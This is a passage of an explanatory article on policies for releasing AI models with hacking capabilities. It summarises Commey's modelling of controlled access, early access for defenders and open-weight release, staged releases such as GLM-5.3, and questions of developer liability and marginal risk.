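Withholding the model delays more defenders than sophisticated attackers in the first case, but mainly delays attackers in the second. Whether withholding is worthwhile also depends on what each group can do with the model, so it can make sense even in the first case if attackers would gain much more than defenders.

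Unlike more capable attackers, people with little money or skill may have no substitute for a model they want to misuse. Withholding the model can keep it from nearly all of them. Safeguards can also deter some of them, even though a sophisticated attacker could remove those safeguards.

Commey compares four policies: keeping a model behind a controlled service, giving selected defenders access before releasing it, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and releasing them with few restrictions in 7%.

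These figures depend on the range of assumptions that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. A narrower range cuts the share of cases in which controlled access is best to 8%, and a wider one raises it to 32%. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative than the totals. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest.

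Early access helps only if defenders act quickly. Suppose that defenders put protection in place at an average rate of *m* a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *a*, and early access lasts *T* years. The chance that a defender has protection before both the attacker's substitute and the public release is

[*m* / (*m* + *a*)] × [1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *a*)*T*)].

Under Commey's main assumptions, about 1.7 years of early access gives a 72% chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, one year of early access gives an 11% chance.

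Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened the hosted model to customers. Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders would have had about a 7% chance of being ready in time, even if only they had been able to use the model during those 11 days.

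A liability rule that discouraged only American releases might do little to delay sophisticated attackers, who could switch to Chinese models. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, and some are much cheaper to use. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a long run cost, at advertised prices, about $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude Opus models. The tests did not measure how quickly attackers could obtain and use these models. Losing an American model might be a bigger problem for hospitals and government agencies that avoid Chinese ones.

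Developer liability also addresses only the risk that a developer releases too much. Commey points out that this may happen when misuse harms other people, but that a developer may withhold too much when it profits from controlling access and ignores the benefits to defenders. Victims of misuse could sue a developer that released a model, but people harmed by an attack that the model could have helped to stop would have little chance of suing a developer that withheld it.

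Courts would also have to decide what to compare a release with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one approach, which is to consider a model's marginal risk, or how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. It also warns that small increases can add up. A court that considered only marginal risk might excuse ten releases in a row because each was only slightly more dangerous than the one before, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than the first.
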